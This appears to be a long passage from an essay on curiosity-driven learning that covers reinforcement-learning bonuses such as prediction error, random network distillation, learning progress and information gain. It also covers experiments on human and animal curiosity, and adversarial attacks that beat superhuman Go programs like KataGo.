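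Bad predictions raise the reward *R*, but this does not train the world model to predict badly, because *R* changes only the policy's settings. The world model's settings change only to reduce its loss.

The model is trained to lower its prediction loss, while the policy is rewarded when that loss is high, and this opposition leads to better predictions. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) called it "adversarial", as Nagel later did. If the policy were also rewarded for low loss, it could do very well by staying in a dark room, where every prediction is correct.

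Lower loss is the world model's aim, at least in the thin sense that training pushes the model towards it. The policy doesn't have this aim, because it would receive the most reward from this bonus if the model never learned anything.

It is harder to say whether lower loss is the aim of the whole system. As the policy keeps moving to unfamiliar places, the average loss on the agent's current observations may stay high even while the model improves, just as a student who always chooses harder problems may get the same marks every week. Testing the model on a fixed set of situations would show the improvement, but the error bonus doesn't measure performance on a fixed set.

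Designers usually want more than what the bonus directly rewards. Pathak and colleagues hoped that curiosity would help an agent reach distant goals, explore in search of new knowledge and learn skills it could use later. Oudeyer's *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes some theories in which curiosity aims to build predictive models, and others in which it is a way of producing varied behavior that may eventually lead to rare rewards. In the second kind of theory, even good predictions are only a means to finding those rewards.

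The agents' behavior shows that the policy favors errors. Burda and colleagues ran agents in 54 simulated environments, mostly Atari video games, without giving them the game score or telling them when a game had ended. In *Breakout*, a player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. Each hit made the pattern of bricks more complicated and harder to predict. Losing the last life brought back the full wall, which the model already predicted well, so the agent learned to stay alive. In a version of *Pong* where curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually grew so long that the game software malfunctioned.

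### Prediction error in learned features

The bonus in Pathak and colleagues' design is

bonus = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(*s*′) − φ(*s*′)‖²

In this formula, *s*′ is the state that follows the agent's action, which in the experiments consisted of the four latest video frames. The network φ turns these frames into a list of 288 numbers, called features. The world model uses the previous features and the action to compute φ̂(*s*′), its prediction of this list. The double bars with the square stand for the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual features. The positive number η scales the bonus. For example, if there were only two features, predicted as 3 and 1 but actually 2 and 3, the sum would be 1 + 4 = 5. With η at 0.2, the bonus would be (0.2/2) × 5 = 0.5.

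The world model predicts features rather than every pixel, because a bonus for errors in predicting pixels would make the agent curious about the wrong things. Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. Nobody can predict where each leaf will be, so the agent would keep watching the leaves even though they don't affect it.

They therefore trained φ on a different task, inferring the agent's action from the states just before and after it. Features that help with this task tend to describe things the agent can affect, such as its own position. The leaves don't help, so φ can omit them. The choice of features thus partly determines what the agent can be curious about.

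### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced the prediction of what happens next with a stranger task. Their bonus is

bonus = ‖*f̂*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)‖²

where *x* is an observation, such as a picture of a room in a game. The target network *f* has random settings that never change, and it turns each picture into a list of essentially arbitrary numbers. The predictor *f̂* learns to reproduce those numbers for the pictures the agent has seen. Its error is usually small for pictures like those and large for unfamiliar ones.

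To check this, they trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of images of another digit. The more examples of the other digit the predictor had seen, the smaller its error on new images of that digit.

The loss therefore measures familiarity. Similarly, a taxi driver who remembers the serial numbers on a street's lamp posts has probably been there many times, but the numbers contain no information about the traffic. The predictor learns a function of the present observation and does not predict the next one, so it is also not a world model as this report uses the term. Burda and colleagues note that even a network learning to output zero for every input can supply a usable bonus, because its errors also tend to shrink with experience.

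Familiarity was a good guide to exploration. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player must find keys and other objects in many rooms. Nagel cites an estimate that random play reaches the first reward about once in 500,000 attempts. Burda and colleagues trained agents on the bonus alone, and these agents consistently found more than half of the rooms. In one run, an agent found 21. When the researchers added the game score to the bonus, their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

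These agents show that a machine can explore well without an accurate model of what will happen next. It may only need to recognize what it has already seen.

### Learning progress

The description of curious machines as getting a reward for improvement is accurate for a different bonus. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, defines it as

bonus = *C*(*p*ₒₗₔ, *h*) − *C*(*p*ₙₑ𝓌, *h*)

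where *h* is the history of everything the agent has done and observed, and *p*ₒₗₔ and *p*ₙₑ𝓌 are the programs that compress this history before and after some learning. *C* is the cost of the compression, for example in bits. If learning reduces the cost from 1,000 bits to 940, the bonus is 60.

Compression and prediction are closely related because a system that gives high probability to what happens can record it with a short code and save the long codes for surprises. Schmidhuber's example is the law of gravity, which takes only a few symbols to write but greatly shortens a record of many falling apples. For a world model, the equivalent bonus is its old prediction loss minus its new one.

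Schmidhuber insists on testing the old and new versions of the model on the same history. Otherwise a robot could compare its earlier loss on moving toys with its present loss on a blank wall, and get a reward for switching to something easier.

A progress bonus also changes as the agent learns. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, call a motivation adaptive if the same situation can be interesting at one stage of development and dull at another. For example, a robot gets a bonus from a new toy while it is learning how the toy moves, but the bonus shrinks once it can predict the toy's movements.

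Oudeyer describes an experiment in which a robot used its progress to choose what to practise. The robot sat in front of joysticks that controlled a toy crane, which could push a ball. It first made the most progress at moving its own hand, which led it to touch a joystick by accident. It then practised with the joysticks and discovered that the crane moved, and eventually the crane reached the ball. The robot learned to move the ball within hours, whereas random movements would have taken far too long. But this was progress in reaching goals the robot had set itself, so the experiment is better evidence about learning skills than about reducing prediction loss.

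The weakness of this bonus is that it takes a lot of computation, because Schmidhuber's formula requires testing each new model on the whole history. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody had a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, so they used prediction error instead.

### Information gain

Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, used a world model that is uncertain about its own settings. Instead of having one fixed setting θ, it assigns a probability to each possible setting. The bonus measures how far an observation changes those probabilities:

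bonus = η × *D*[*p*(θ | *h*, *a*, *s*′) ‖ *p*(θ | *h*)]

Here *p*(θ | *h*) gives the probabilities based on the history *h*, and *p*(θ | *h*, *a*, *s*′) gives them after the agent has also taken action *a* and observed the next state *s*′. The number η again sets the strength. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is the average, across all settings, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, weighted by the new probabilities.

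Suppose an agent's model gives equal probability to a door leading to a staircase and to it leading to a corridor. When the agent opens the door and sees a staircase, the probability of the correct hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 1, a gain of log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit. Opening the door again produces no further gain because the probability is already 1.

Exact calculations are usually impossible for a neural network, so Houthooft and colleagues used an approximation. They tested it on simulated agents that received a reward only for a definite success, such as swinging a pole upright or moving a model cheetah forward more than five units. Agents that explored only by adding random noise to their movements almost never succeeded, and agents with the bonus did much better.

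They also showed that information gain is closely related to Schmidhuber's compression progress. Under an idealized assumption, compression progress is the same divergence with the old and new probabilities swapped. In their experiments, the choice between the two versions made no significant difference.

But information gain can reward an agent for moving away from the truth. Suppose a coin is fair, and a model gives probability 0.8 to its being fair and 0.2 to its having two heads. The coin lands heads. The probability that it is fair should now fall to about 0.67, which is further from the truth, yet the agent has gained about 0.07 bits. The divergence is never negative, so every change in the model's probabilities counts as a gain. The agent, like Tess opening a history book that might have a misprint, can expect evidence to help on average, but it gets the bonus even when the evidence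 misleads it.

### The part of the loss that learning can remove

To compare these bonuses, it helps to split the prediction loss into two parts. Take the logarithmic score from the discussion of Tess, with logarithms to base 2 so that the loss comes out in bits. Suppose outcome *i* has true probability *pᵢ* and the model gives it probability *qᵢ*. The loss when *i* happens is −log₂ *qᵢ*, so the expected loss is

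−Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *qᵢ*

where Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. Subtracting and adding Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ* gives

expected loss = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ* + Σ *pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*)

The first sum, called the entropy, doesn't contain *q*, so changing the model cannot change it. It is the irreducible uncertainty. The second sum is the divergence of the model from the true probabilities. It is zero when the model's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise.

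Suppose a bent coin lands heads three times in four, but a model gives heads and tails equal probability. Its expected loss is 1 bit per toss. About 0.81 bits of this is irreducible, and the model could remove the other 0.19 bits by learning the true probability of heads.

The true probabilities are the probabilities given what the model can observe. The next card in a shuffled pack is already fixed, but it is random for a model that can't see it. A model may also be too simple to learn a pattern that is in principle predictable from what it observes. The loss that remains for this reason is part of the divergence, but this model will never remove it. The policy gets the same bonus in either case.

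An error bonus rewards the agent for both parts of the loss, the entropy and the divergence. Burda and colleagues point out that even an agent with a perfect model would expect a bonus equal to the entropy, and so would seek the most random outcomes. A progress bonus subtracts the new loss from the old one, so the entropy cancels and only the fall in the divergence is rewarded.

### A wall, a pattern and a coin

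Suppose an agent can look at a blank wall, a lamp or a coin that someone keeps tossing. The wall never changes, and the agent's model already predicts it perfectly. The lamp shows red or green according to a fixed rule that the model hasn't learned yet. At first the model gives each colour a probability of one half, so its loss is 1 bit. Over ten looks the loss falls steadily to 0.1 bits and stays there. The model then gives the right colour a probability of about 0.93. The coin is fair, so the model's loss stays at 1 bit on every toss.

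The table shows what the agent would collect by looking 100 times at just one of these. The error bonus is one point per bit of loss, and the progress bonus is one point per bit by which the loss falls.

| | Blank wall | Lamp with a pattern | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the first look (bits) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss from the tenth look on (bits) | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Irreducible part of the loss (bits) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
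| Total error bonus | 0 | 14.5 | 100 |
| Total progress bonus | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The error bonus makes the coin by far the best choice, although the agent learns nothing from it. The progress bonus favours the lamp, but only until the model has learned the rule. After that, none of the three earns a progress bonus, and the agent has to find something else to learn. Schmidhuber makes the same point about a dark room, which is completely predictable, and a screen of white noise, which is completely unpredictable. Both are boring because neither allows further progress.

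The lamp and the coin look the same at first, because the loss is 1 bit for each. An agent with a progress bonus has to try both for a while or predict where it will make progress. Schmidhuber's 1991 system made this prediction with a second network, which learned how much the predictor was likely to change.

An information-gain bonus would also be higher for the lamp. For the coin, it would be zero if the model already assigned no probability to the coin being biased, and would shrink with further flips if the model were still estimating the bias. A bonus from random network distillation would fade for all three, because a wall, two colours and two sides of a coin soon become familiar. The learner would not get stuck on the coin, but the method would not have detected that the lamp followed a rule.

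### The noisy television

Schmidhuber's first designs for curious machines, from 1990, rewarded an agent in proportion to its predictor's errors. He later wrote that they "optimistically assumed" that the predictor would improve wherever its error was high. By 1991 he was recommending rewards for improvement instead, because an agent rewarded for error might spend its time on noise. This flaw became known as the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent cannot stop watching a television that shows static.

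For many years the error bonus nevertheless worked well in games. In the large-scale study, agents with features like those of Pathak and colleagues outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. Neither kind of agent received the score as a reward. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers lay out games so that exploring leads to success. In a few games, though, a curious agent did worse than a random one.

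Since the noisy-TV problem had not appeared in any of these games, Burda and colleagues built a maze to produce it. The maze had nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the room furthest from the start. Agents that got only this reward never found the goal, whereas agents that also got a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze, along with an action that changed the channel at random. This drastically slowed learning, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if the experiment ran for long enough.

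The result was a setback for learned features, which Pathak and colleagues had argued would ignore anything the agent couldn't influence, like the leaves. This agent had a remote control, so it could change the picture but could not predict what would appear. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that the method is vulnerable to noise that depends on the agent's actions. A change of channel is good evidence that the agent pressed the button, so features that help to identify actions will tend to include the picture.

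Random network distillation avoids part of the problem because its target is a fixed function. The same picture always gets the same numbers, so the task contains no randomness. Static is still difficult because no two frames are exactly alike. The bonus will fade only if the predictor learns to treat different frames of static similarly.

### Later versions of the random target

That ability to generalize can also remove too much of the bonus. If the predictor learned to copy the random target for every possible picture, its error would be low even in rooms the agent had never entered. Burda and colleagues considered this objection and replied that ordinary training did not generalize that far in their test with handwritten digits. But *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists the bonus's disappearance as the predictor adapts as a serious drawback. A second drawback is that the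 method works only with suitable initial settings for the random network.

*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) modifies the method by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution (a bell curve) instead of using one fixed output for each observation. It uses statistics of these outputs to make the bonus more consistent and to calculate how the bonus will shrink. The calculation assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, but similar states may get similar distributions because a neural network produces them.

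This design gives engineers better control over how quickly the curiosity bonus for a place shrinks. Its predictor still learns the outputs of an arbitrary network, so a fall in the predictor's loss doesn't mean the agent can better predict what its actions will do.

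## What experiments on people and animals show about the target of curiosity

The difference between an error bonus and a progress bonus suggests a way to test natural curiosity. Someone who just wants answers might want to know how a covered coin has landed, even though knowing won't help them predict the next toss. A learner that seeks progress would ignore the coin and turn to whatever it was getting better at predicting. Most of the experiments below tested only one of these ideas, so the comparison is often indirect.

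### Trivia questions

In *The Wick in the Candle of Learning* (2009), Kang, Hsu and colleagues gave people 40 trivia questions. Participants guessed each answer, then rated their confidence in the guess and their curiosity about the right answer. Kidd and Hayden report that people were least curious when they had no idea of the answer or were almost sure of it, and most curious when they had some idea but lacked confidence.

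*The wick in the candle of learning* also describes a follow-up experiment in which people spent more of a limited supply of tokens, or more time waiting, to get answers when they were more curious, even though they could have simply looked up the answers after the session. They seem to have wanted particular answers, and to have wanted them soon.

The peak in curiosity at middling confidence is harder to interpret. It fits a proposal by the psychologist George Loewenstein, one of Kang's co-authors, that curiosity comes from noticing a gap in what one knows, and that a little information makes people want more. A simple drive for information gain would instead make people most curious when they had no idea of the answer, since they would then have the most to learn from it. But learning progress could also explain the peak if people expect to absorb little from an answer on a wholly unfamiliar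 topic. We can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right, because the researchers did not control how confident people were, and people who have some idea of an answer probably also care more about the topic.

### Paying for useless information

Animals also seek information that brings them no extra reward. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which thirsty mice could poke their noses into either of two ports, with the same chance of water at each. Only the smells at one port predicted whether water was coming. The mice chose that port 78% of the time.

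However, a smell that regularly comes before water may become pleasant in itself, an effect psychologists call conditioned reinforcement. The mice may therefore have wanted that smell more than the information. *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement* found that both motives affect where monkeys look.

Wang and Hayden (2019), in *Monkeys are curious about counterfactual outcomes*, designed an experiment to avoid this problem. They counted an animal as curious only if it gave up some reward for information, the information had no immediate use, and the animal gave up more when more information was available. Their macaques gave up some of a fluid reward to find out what they would have received if they had chosen differently. This information did not predict any future reward. The monkeys also gave up more when the outcome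 had higher entropy, meaning it was more uncertain. For example, an even gamble between two amounts has an entropy of 1 bit, whereas one with a 90% chance of the larger amount has about 0.47 bits.

This is good evidence that the monkeys want answers rather than learning progress. If one gamble carries no information about the next, finding out how it would have ended doesn't improve a monkey's later predictions. But a machine rewarded for its prediction errors would also prefer the more uncertain gambles, even if its model of them were perfect. So the experiment doesn't show whether a monkey wants to know the outcome or just likes surprises. Kidd and Hayden also caution that a monkey in this kind of experiment may wrongly assume that what it sees will be useful later.

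Other monkeys have shown less interest. In a different gambling task, capuchins and rhesus macaques looked at counterfactual outcomes no more often than chance would predict, although people looked more often. *Do Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella) Diagnose Causal Relations* reports an experiment in which certain objects activated a machine. The capuchins tested objects on the machine when this could bring them food immediately, but stopped when it could not, even though they could have learned from a test which object to choose on the next trial. So the evidence from macaques may not apply to monkeys in general.

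People will pay for information that has little use, even when it makes them feel worse. FitzGibbon, Komiya and Murayama (2021), in *The Lure of Counterfactual Curiosity*, used a game in which players inflate a virtual balloon to win more, but lose their winnings if it bursts. In five experiments with 150 adults in total, and a sixth with 361, players paid to learn how much they could have won. The information led to regret and did not improve their later play.

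### The shock pens

*The Pandora Effect* (Hsee and Ruan, 2016) tested whether people would risk pain to settle a question. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*, 54 students waited in a room with ten pens, supposedly left over from another experiment. Some students saw five pens with red stickers, which would give an electric shock when clicked, and five with green stickers, which would not. The others saw ten pens with yellow stickers and learned only that some had batteries. On average, students clicked about five pens when the stickers were yellow, but only about three when they were red and green.

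People may simply have wanted to try one pen of each kind, which takes only two clicks if the pens are marked but usually takes more if they are not. Scientific American's *Why People Try Repulsive Things* describes a second study that addressed this possibility by giving everyone ten pens of each color. People clicked 42% of the uncertain pens and only 14% of the others.

In a third study, people could click on 48 buttons, each of which played the sound of either running water or nails on a chalkboard. They clicked about 39 when most of the buttons were unmarked and about 28 when most were marked. People who clicked more felt worse afterwards. In another study, with hidden pictures of insects, people uncovered fewer pictures if they first had to predict how they would feel.

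These results show that curiosity can outweigh comfort, but they don't show what curiosity aims at. Clicking a pen reveals whether it has a battery, which both answers a question and makes that pen predictable from then on. A machine with a progress bonus could therefore click it too. The monkeys' gambles are a better test because each one was over once the monkey saw the result.

### Choosing what to learn

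In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), people chose among activities that offered different amounts to learn. The researchers analyzed data from 382 adults who played an online game about four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn, a player chose a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out whether the guess was right.

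In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined their food. In the next, they differed in two features but only one mattered. In the third, both mattered. In the last family, the computer assigned the food at random each time, so there was nothing to learn. Everyone tried each family 15 times and then had 250 free choices. The researchers told 196 people to learn as much as possible about all four families for a test, and told the other 186 to choose whatever they liked.

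| Monster family | Choices by people told to learn | Choices by people free to play |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, which matters | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| Two features, one matters | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features, both matter | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

Neither group as a whole appears to have sought progress. People who were free to play chose the easiest family most often, although most of them must soon have had little left to learn about it. They chose the random family about as often as they would have by chance. People preparing for a test chose the random family more than a third of the time.

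We would expect that last figure if people wanted an answer. They did not know that the food was random, so what these monsters ate still seemed to them an open question. Someone seeking progress would have left once their guesses stopped improving. But these people also expected a test on all four families, which gave them a practical reason to work on the one they understood least.

The case for learning progress comes from a model of each person's choices. It gives each family a score:

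score = *w*₁ × *PC* + *w*₂ × *LP*

*PC* is the person's success rate over their last 15 guesses about that family, and *LP* is the change in success rate between the earlier and later parts of those guesses. In the model, people tend to choose families with higher scores, and the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ are estimated separately for each person. A negative *w*₁ means the person prefers families they often get wrong.

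The model with both terms fitted better than a model with either term alone for 71% of the people told to learn and 74% of those free to play, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. Ten and colleagues conclude that people are sensitive to learning progress whether or not anyone tells them to learn.

People were sensitive to progress, which is a much weaker claim than that they generally seek it. The average weight on progress was close to zero, at 0.08 on a normalized scale in the free group and 0.06 in the other, with standard deviations above 0.6. Changes in success helped to predict people's choices, but they must have made some people less likely to choose an activity.

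Following progress seemed to help people learn. Among those whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly preferred whatever they got wrong. The second group spent more of their time on the random family. Similarly, a machine that encounters noise does better with a progress bonus than with an error bonus. However, the researchers did not assign people to these groups, so those who followed progress may have been better learners for other reasons.

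Poli, Meyer and colleagues, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, found a more straightforward attraction to learning progress. People explored environments with noisy but learnable sequences of events. They were more likely to stay in an environment when they were making more progress there. When they moved on, both expected progress and novelty influenced which environment they chose next.

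People may not be able to report their progress accurately, though. In *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search space* (Baranes and colleagues, 2014), people chose among 64 short games and later rated how much they had improved at some of them. Their ratings were unrelated to their actual improvement (a correlation of 0.10) and to which games they had chosen (−0.06). The ratings correlated with their average performance (0.58), so people may have mistaken being good at a game for getting better at it. Actual improvement was small, which makes this a weak test, but it is still a reason to distrust studies that only ask people how much they are learning.

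Researchers also disagree about how to measure learning progress. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue that a learner should respond to the size of a change in performance regardless of its direction, so a sudden drop would attract attention just as a rise does. They call for new experiments to tell the definitions apart.

### When the environment decides

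Dubey and Griffiths, in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, suggest that the same person may prefer unfamiliar things in one setting and half-familiar things in another. They imagine someone in San Francisco who has no interest in the weather in Kakamega, Kenya, until a new job requires moving there.

In their model, a learner that has met something *h* times has confidence *c* = 1 − e^(−γ*h*) of responding to it correctly, where γ is how quickly it learns. If *p* is the probability of needing that response in future, the value of knowing it is *p* × *c*. Curiosity is the rate at which another encounter would raise this value:

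curiosity = *p* × γ × (1 − *c*)

If everything is equally likely to come up again, *p* is constant, and curiosity is highest for what the learner knows least about. But if things that came up often before are more likely to come up again, *p* rises with *h*. Curiosity then peaks at an intermediate confidence of about 0.63, because the learner hardly ever needs what it has rarely met and already knows what it meets all the time.

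This is a kind of learning progress, since γ × (1 − *c*) is the rate at which confidence grows. In the model, progress matters only to the extent that it will be useful.

To test this, Dubey and Griffiths used the 40 questions from Kang's study and analyzed the choices of 253 people. People first rated their curiosity, as in the original study, and it again peaked at middling confidence. They then learned that they would be quizzed on ten of the questions and earn eight cents for each correct answer. Before the quiz, they could reveal any answer by waiting ten seconds. In one group, questions a person felt confident about were more likely to appear in the quiz, and people mostly revealed answers they were moderately confident about. In the other group, the quiz questions were chosen at random, and people mostly revealed the answers they were least confident about.

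In a second experiment, 209 people played three games in which they had to discover a sequence of one, three or six key presses. They had 30 practice guesses before a round in which they could win 25 cents. When all three games were equally likely to come up in that round, people used the most guesses on the three-press game. They used the most on the six-press game, the hardest, if they had already had more practice or if that game had an 80% chance of coming up.

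The money makes these results hard to interpret, because someone with no curiosity who only wanted to do well in the quiz would have made similar choices. Dubey and Griffiths accept this, because they count any search for information as curiosity, whatever its motive. On Haziza's account, people who want an answer only for the money aren't curious. The experiments show that people adapt their studying sensibly to what they will need. Curiosity may well adapt in the same way, but only the ratings at the start measured it without a prize.

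### Why these experiments cannot identify the satisfier

Most of these experiments measure what makes people or animals start looking for information, and how much they will give up for it. But an animal may look for information without wanting an answer. Kidd and Hayden point out that the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, gathers information as it searches for food, and that a network of three neurons could produce this behavior.

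The experiments also don't separate knowledge from true belief. People who read the answer to a trivia question had no reason to doubt it, and people who clicked a pen felt the shock, so both groups came to believe the truth and to know it at the same moment. If the researchers had secretly given out false answers, people would presumably have stopped wondering just as quickly. That would support Kvanvig's claim about when curiosity ends, but Whitcomb could reply that the false answers had ended curiosity without satisfying it, like the pill that takes away hunger.

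A better experiment would keep people's credences the same and vary only whether they know. Suppose, as in the lottery example, that a machine draws a ball and hides it. One group learns that 99 of the 100 balls in the machine were blue. The other group learns that half the balls were blue, and that a camera which is right 99% of the time has identified the hidden ball as blue. In both groups, a rational person's credence that the ball is blue is 0.99. If the ball is blue, both groups have a true belief, but many philosophers would say that only the second group can know it.

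Everyone could then choose to wait ten seconds to look at the ball. If curiosity depends only on accuracy, equal numbers in each group should wait. The same is true if curiosity is a simple drive for information gain, because a look would be equally informative to both groups. If only knowledge satisfies curiosity, more people in the first group should wait. Some people might trust a camera more than the odds, so the researchers would have to ask participants how confident they were and compare only those with the same confidence.

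None of the experiments above did this. Even a clear difference would not settle the question, because a defender of justified true belief could still appeal to Kelp's strict definition of justification.

Gettier cases are even harder to test because, as with the scientist and her stacks of reports, anything the researchers tell people about their luck will either give them knowledge or make them doubt the answer. The researchers could explain everything afterwards and ask whether people had really found out what they wanted to know. The replies would be evidence of how people judge such cases, much like Beddor's survey about Tess, but would not directly measure curiosity.

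## Whether reducing prediction loss is a way of coming to know

A world model improves by reducing its prediction loss. Nagel argues that when this kind of learning goes well, it gives an agent knowledge in the full philosophical sense, a state the agent can have only about things that are true. If she is right, a machine that learns to predict better gains knowledge, even if its designers built it for another purpose.

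### From surprise to knowledge

She starts her argument by citing the standard model of conditioning in animals, on which "organisms only learn when events violate their expectations". Someone who expects a corridor behind a door learns little from seeing one, but more from seeing a staircase. Surprise is therefore a sign that there is something to learn. An animal that finds surprise rewarding will tend to seek out chances to learn, even if it has no concept of knowledge.

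An animal's false expectations keep producing errors, and each error pushes the animal to revise them, while true expectations produce no such errors and so survive. Pavlov's dogs salivated at the sound of a metronome because meat usually followed it, and the response faded once the meat stopped coming. Nagel concludes that knowledge is "the natural endpoint of reinforcement learning", though she grants that an agent will have many misconceptions along the way.

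On her view, a representation that lasts because it is true is a factive mental state, and knowledge is a state of this type. It is factive because its truth explains why the agent still has it, and mental because it guides what the agent does. Curiosity aims at a gain in knowledge and uses surprise as its signal, but surprise can occur without that gain, as when an illusion surprises an animal and leaves it with a false belief.

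Surprise in Nagel's sense differs slightly from prediction loss. She says that television static is unsurprising because we have no particular expectations about it, yet a world model's loss on static is very high. One way to capture the difference is to subtract the model's expected loss from its actual loss. If a model assigns heads a probability of one half, its expected and actual losses are both 1 bit, so the excess is zero. If it assigns an outcome a probability of 99%, its expected loss is about 0.08 bits, but its actual loss is about 6.6 bits when the outcome fails to occur. Nagel's argument fits a reward for this excess better than it fits the simple error bonus, which never stops rewarding a model for observing coin tosses.

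### What AlphaZero knows about chess

Nagel's main example of a machine with knowledge, AlphaZero, has no curiosity. This DeepMind program learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), it searches possible continuations to find better moves than its neural network would choose alone, then trains the network on those moves. The improved network makes the next search better. *Learning to Play* adds that this creates a natural curriculum, because the examples get harder as the program improves.

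AlphaZero's only rewards are 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. At first it rates moves at random, and it might win a game by luck. But Nagel argues that those ratings won't last, because the program soon loses to opponents who play slightly differently. After millions of varied games, its ratings generally reflect how much each move helps it to win. She thinks its choice of the best move is often "not just correct, but safely correct", especially late in a game. To choose correctly, it only has to rank the moves properly, so it could know that a rook move is best while being slightly wrong about how good the move is.

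The traveller with the stopped clock was right by luck, and luck of this kind rarely lasts across many different situations. Suppose a model learned to tell the time from pictures of that clock, all taken at ten past four. Its loss would be zero, although it would be right only by luck. Pictures from other times of day would produce errors, and training on them would stop the model from relying on the clock.

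If AlphaZero can gain knowledge without curiosity, animals need some other reason to be curious. Nagel's answer is that the natural world rarely provides rewards. A chess game averages about 40 moves a side, so the program soon gets feedback on whether its moves worked. Food and mates are much rarer, and the actions that lead to them can take much longer. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are also rare, AlphaZero's successor MuZero scored no points after a million rounds of training, whereas an average person scores about 4,700 and curious agents do well.

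If Nagel is right about AlphaZero, a machine's reward does not determine whether it knows anything. AlphaZero is rewarded for winning, and an error bonus rewards failed predictions, but either reward could lead to knowledge as a by-product.

The claim that a representation lasts *because it is true* is less secure. Training preserves the network's general way of judging positions, not each judgement separately. A method that is right in almost every position the program meets will survive, along with its mistakes in other positions. Nagel can say that the correct judgements are knowledge and the mistaken ones aren't. But a correct judgement might still be right by luck, if the same method would have gone wrong in a very similar position. Whether it is knowledge then depends on whether it is safe, meaning that it could not easily have been wrong. Researchers have tested this by looking for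 positions where a very strong program goes wrong.

### How weak play beats superhuman programs

They did so in Go, where two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. Part of its network predicts who will win from a given position, and training reduces the loss on that prediction.

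Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs to beat KataGo. These attackers played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use its network to predict its moves. The most successful one gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. It won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of a smaller set of games when KataGo used 10 million steps, which takes more than an hour per move even on expensive home computers.

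The attacker plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo because KataGo badly misjudges the ring. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. In the games the attacker won, KataGo's loss on predicting the result was far higher for most of the game than when it played against itself.

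The trick doesn't depend on one unusual sequence of moves. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Wang and colleagues also describe separate work by Finbarr Timbers and others, whose attacker beat a copy of AlphaZero in 90% of Go games when the copy did not search ahead, and in 65% when it used 800 search steps.

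A program can lose from a bad position without having misjudged it. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone head start, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). The head start put his estimated chance of winning the deciding game at 99% from the beginning, and he protected the lead with cautious play.

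### Attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions that contained such rings. The original attacker soon lost almost every game, but after further training it won 47% of games against a defended version that used 4,096 search steps.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was KataGo's own method of training on ring positions. In the second, the researchers trained an attacker, then trained KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defence. The table gives the win rates of attackers that use a ring, including one figure from the researchers' summary, *Beyond the Board*.

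| Program | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on more ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
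| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

With the defences, attackers needed more computing power and won less often, and each defence worked well against attacks the program had already faced. But a slightly different ring could still defeat the program, although people find such variations no harder to handle. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 search steps.

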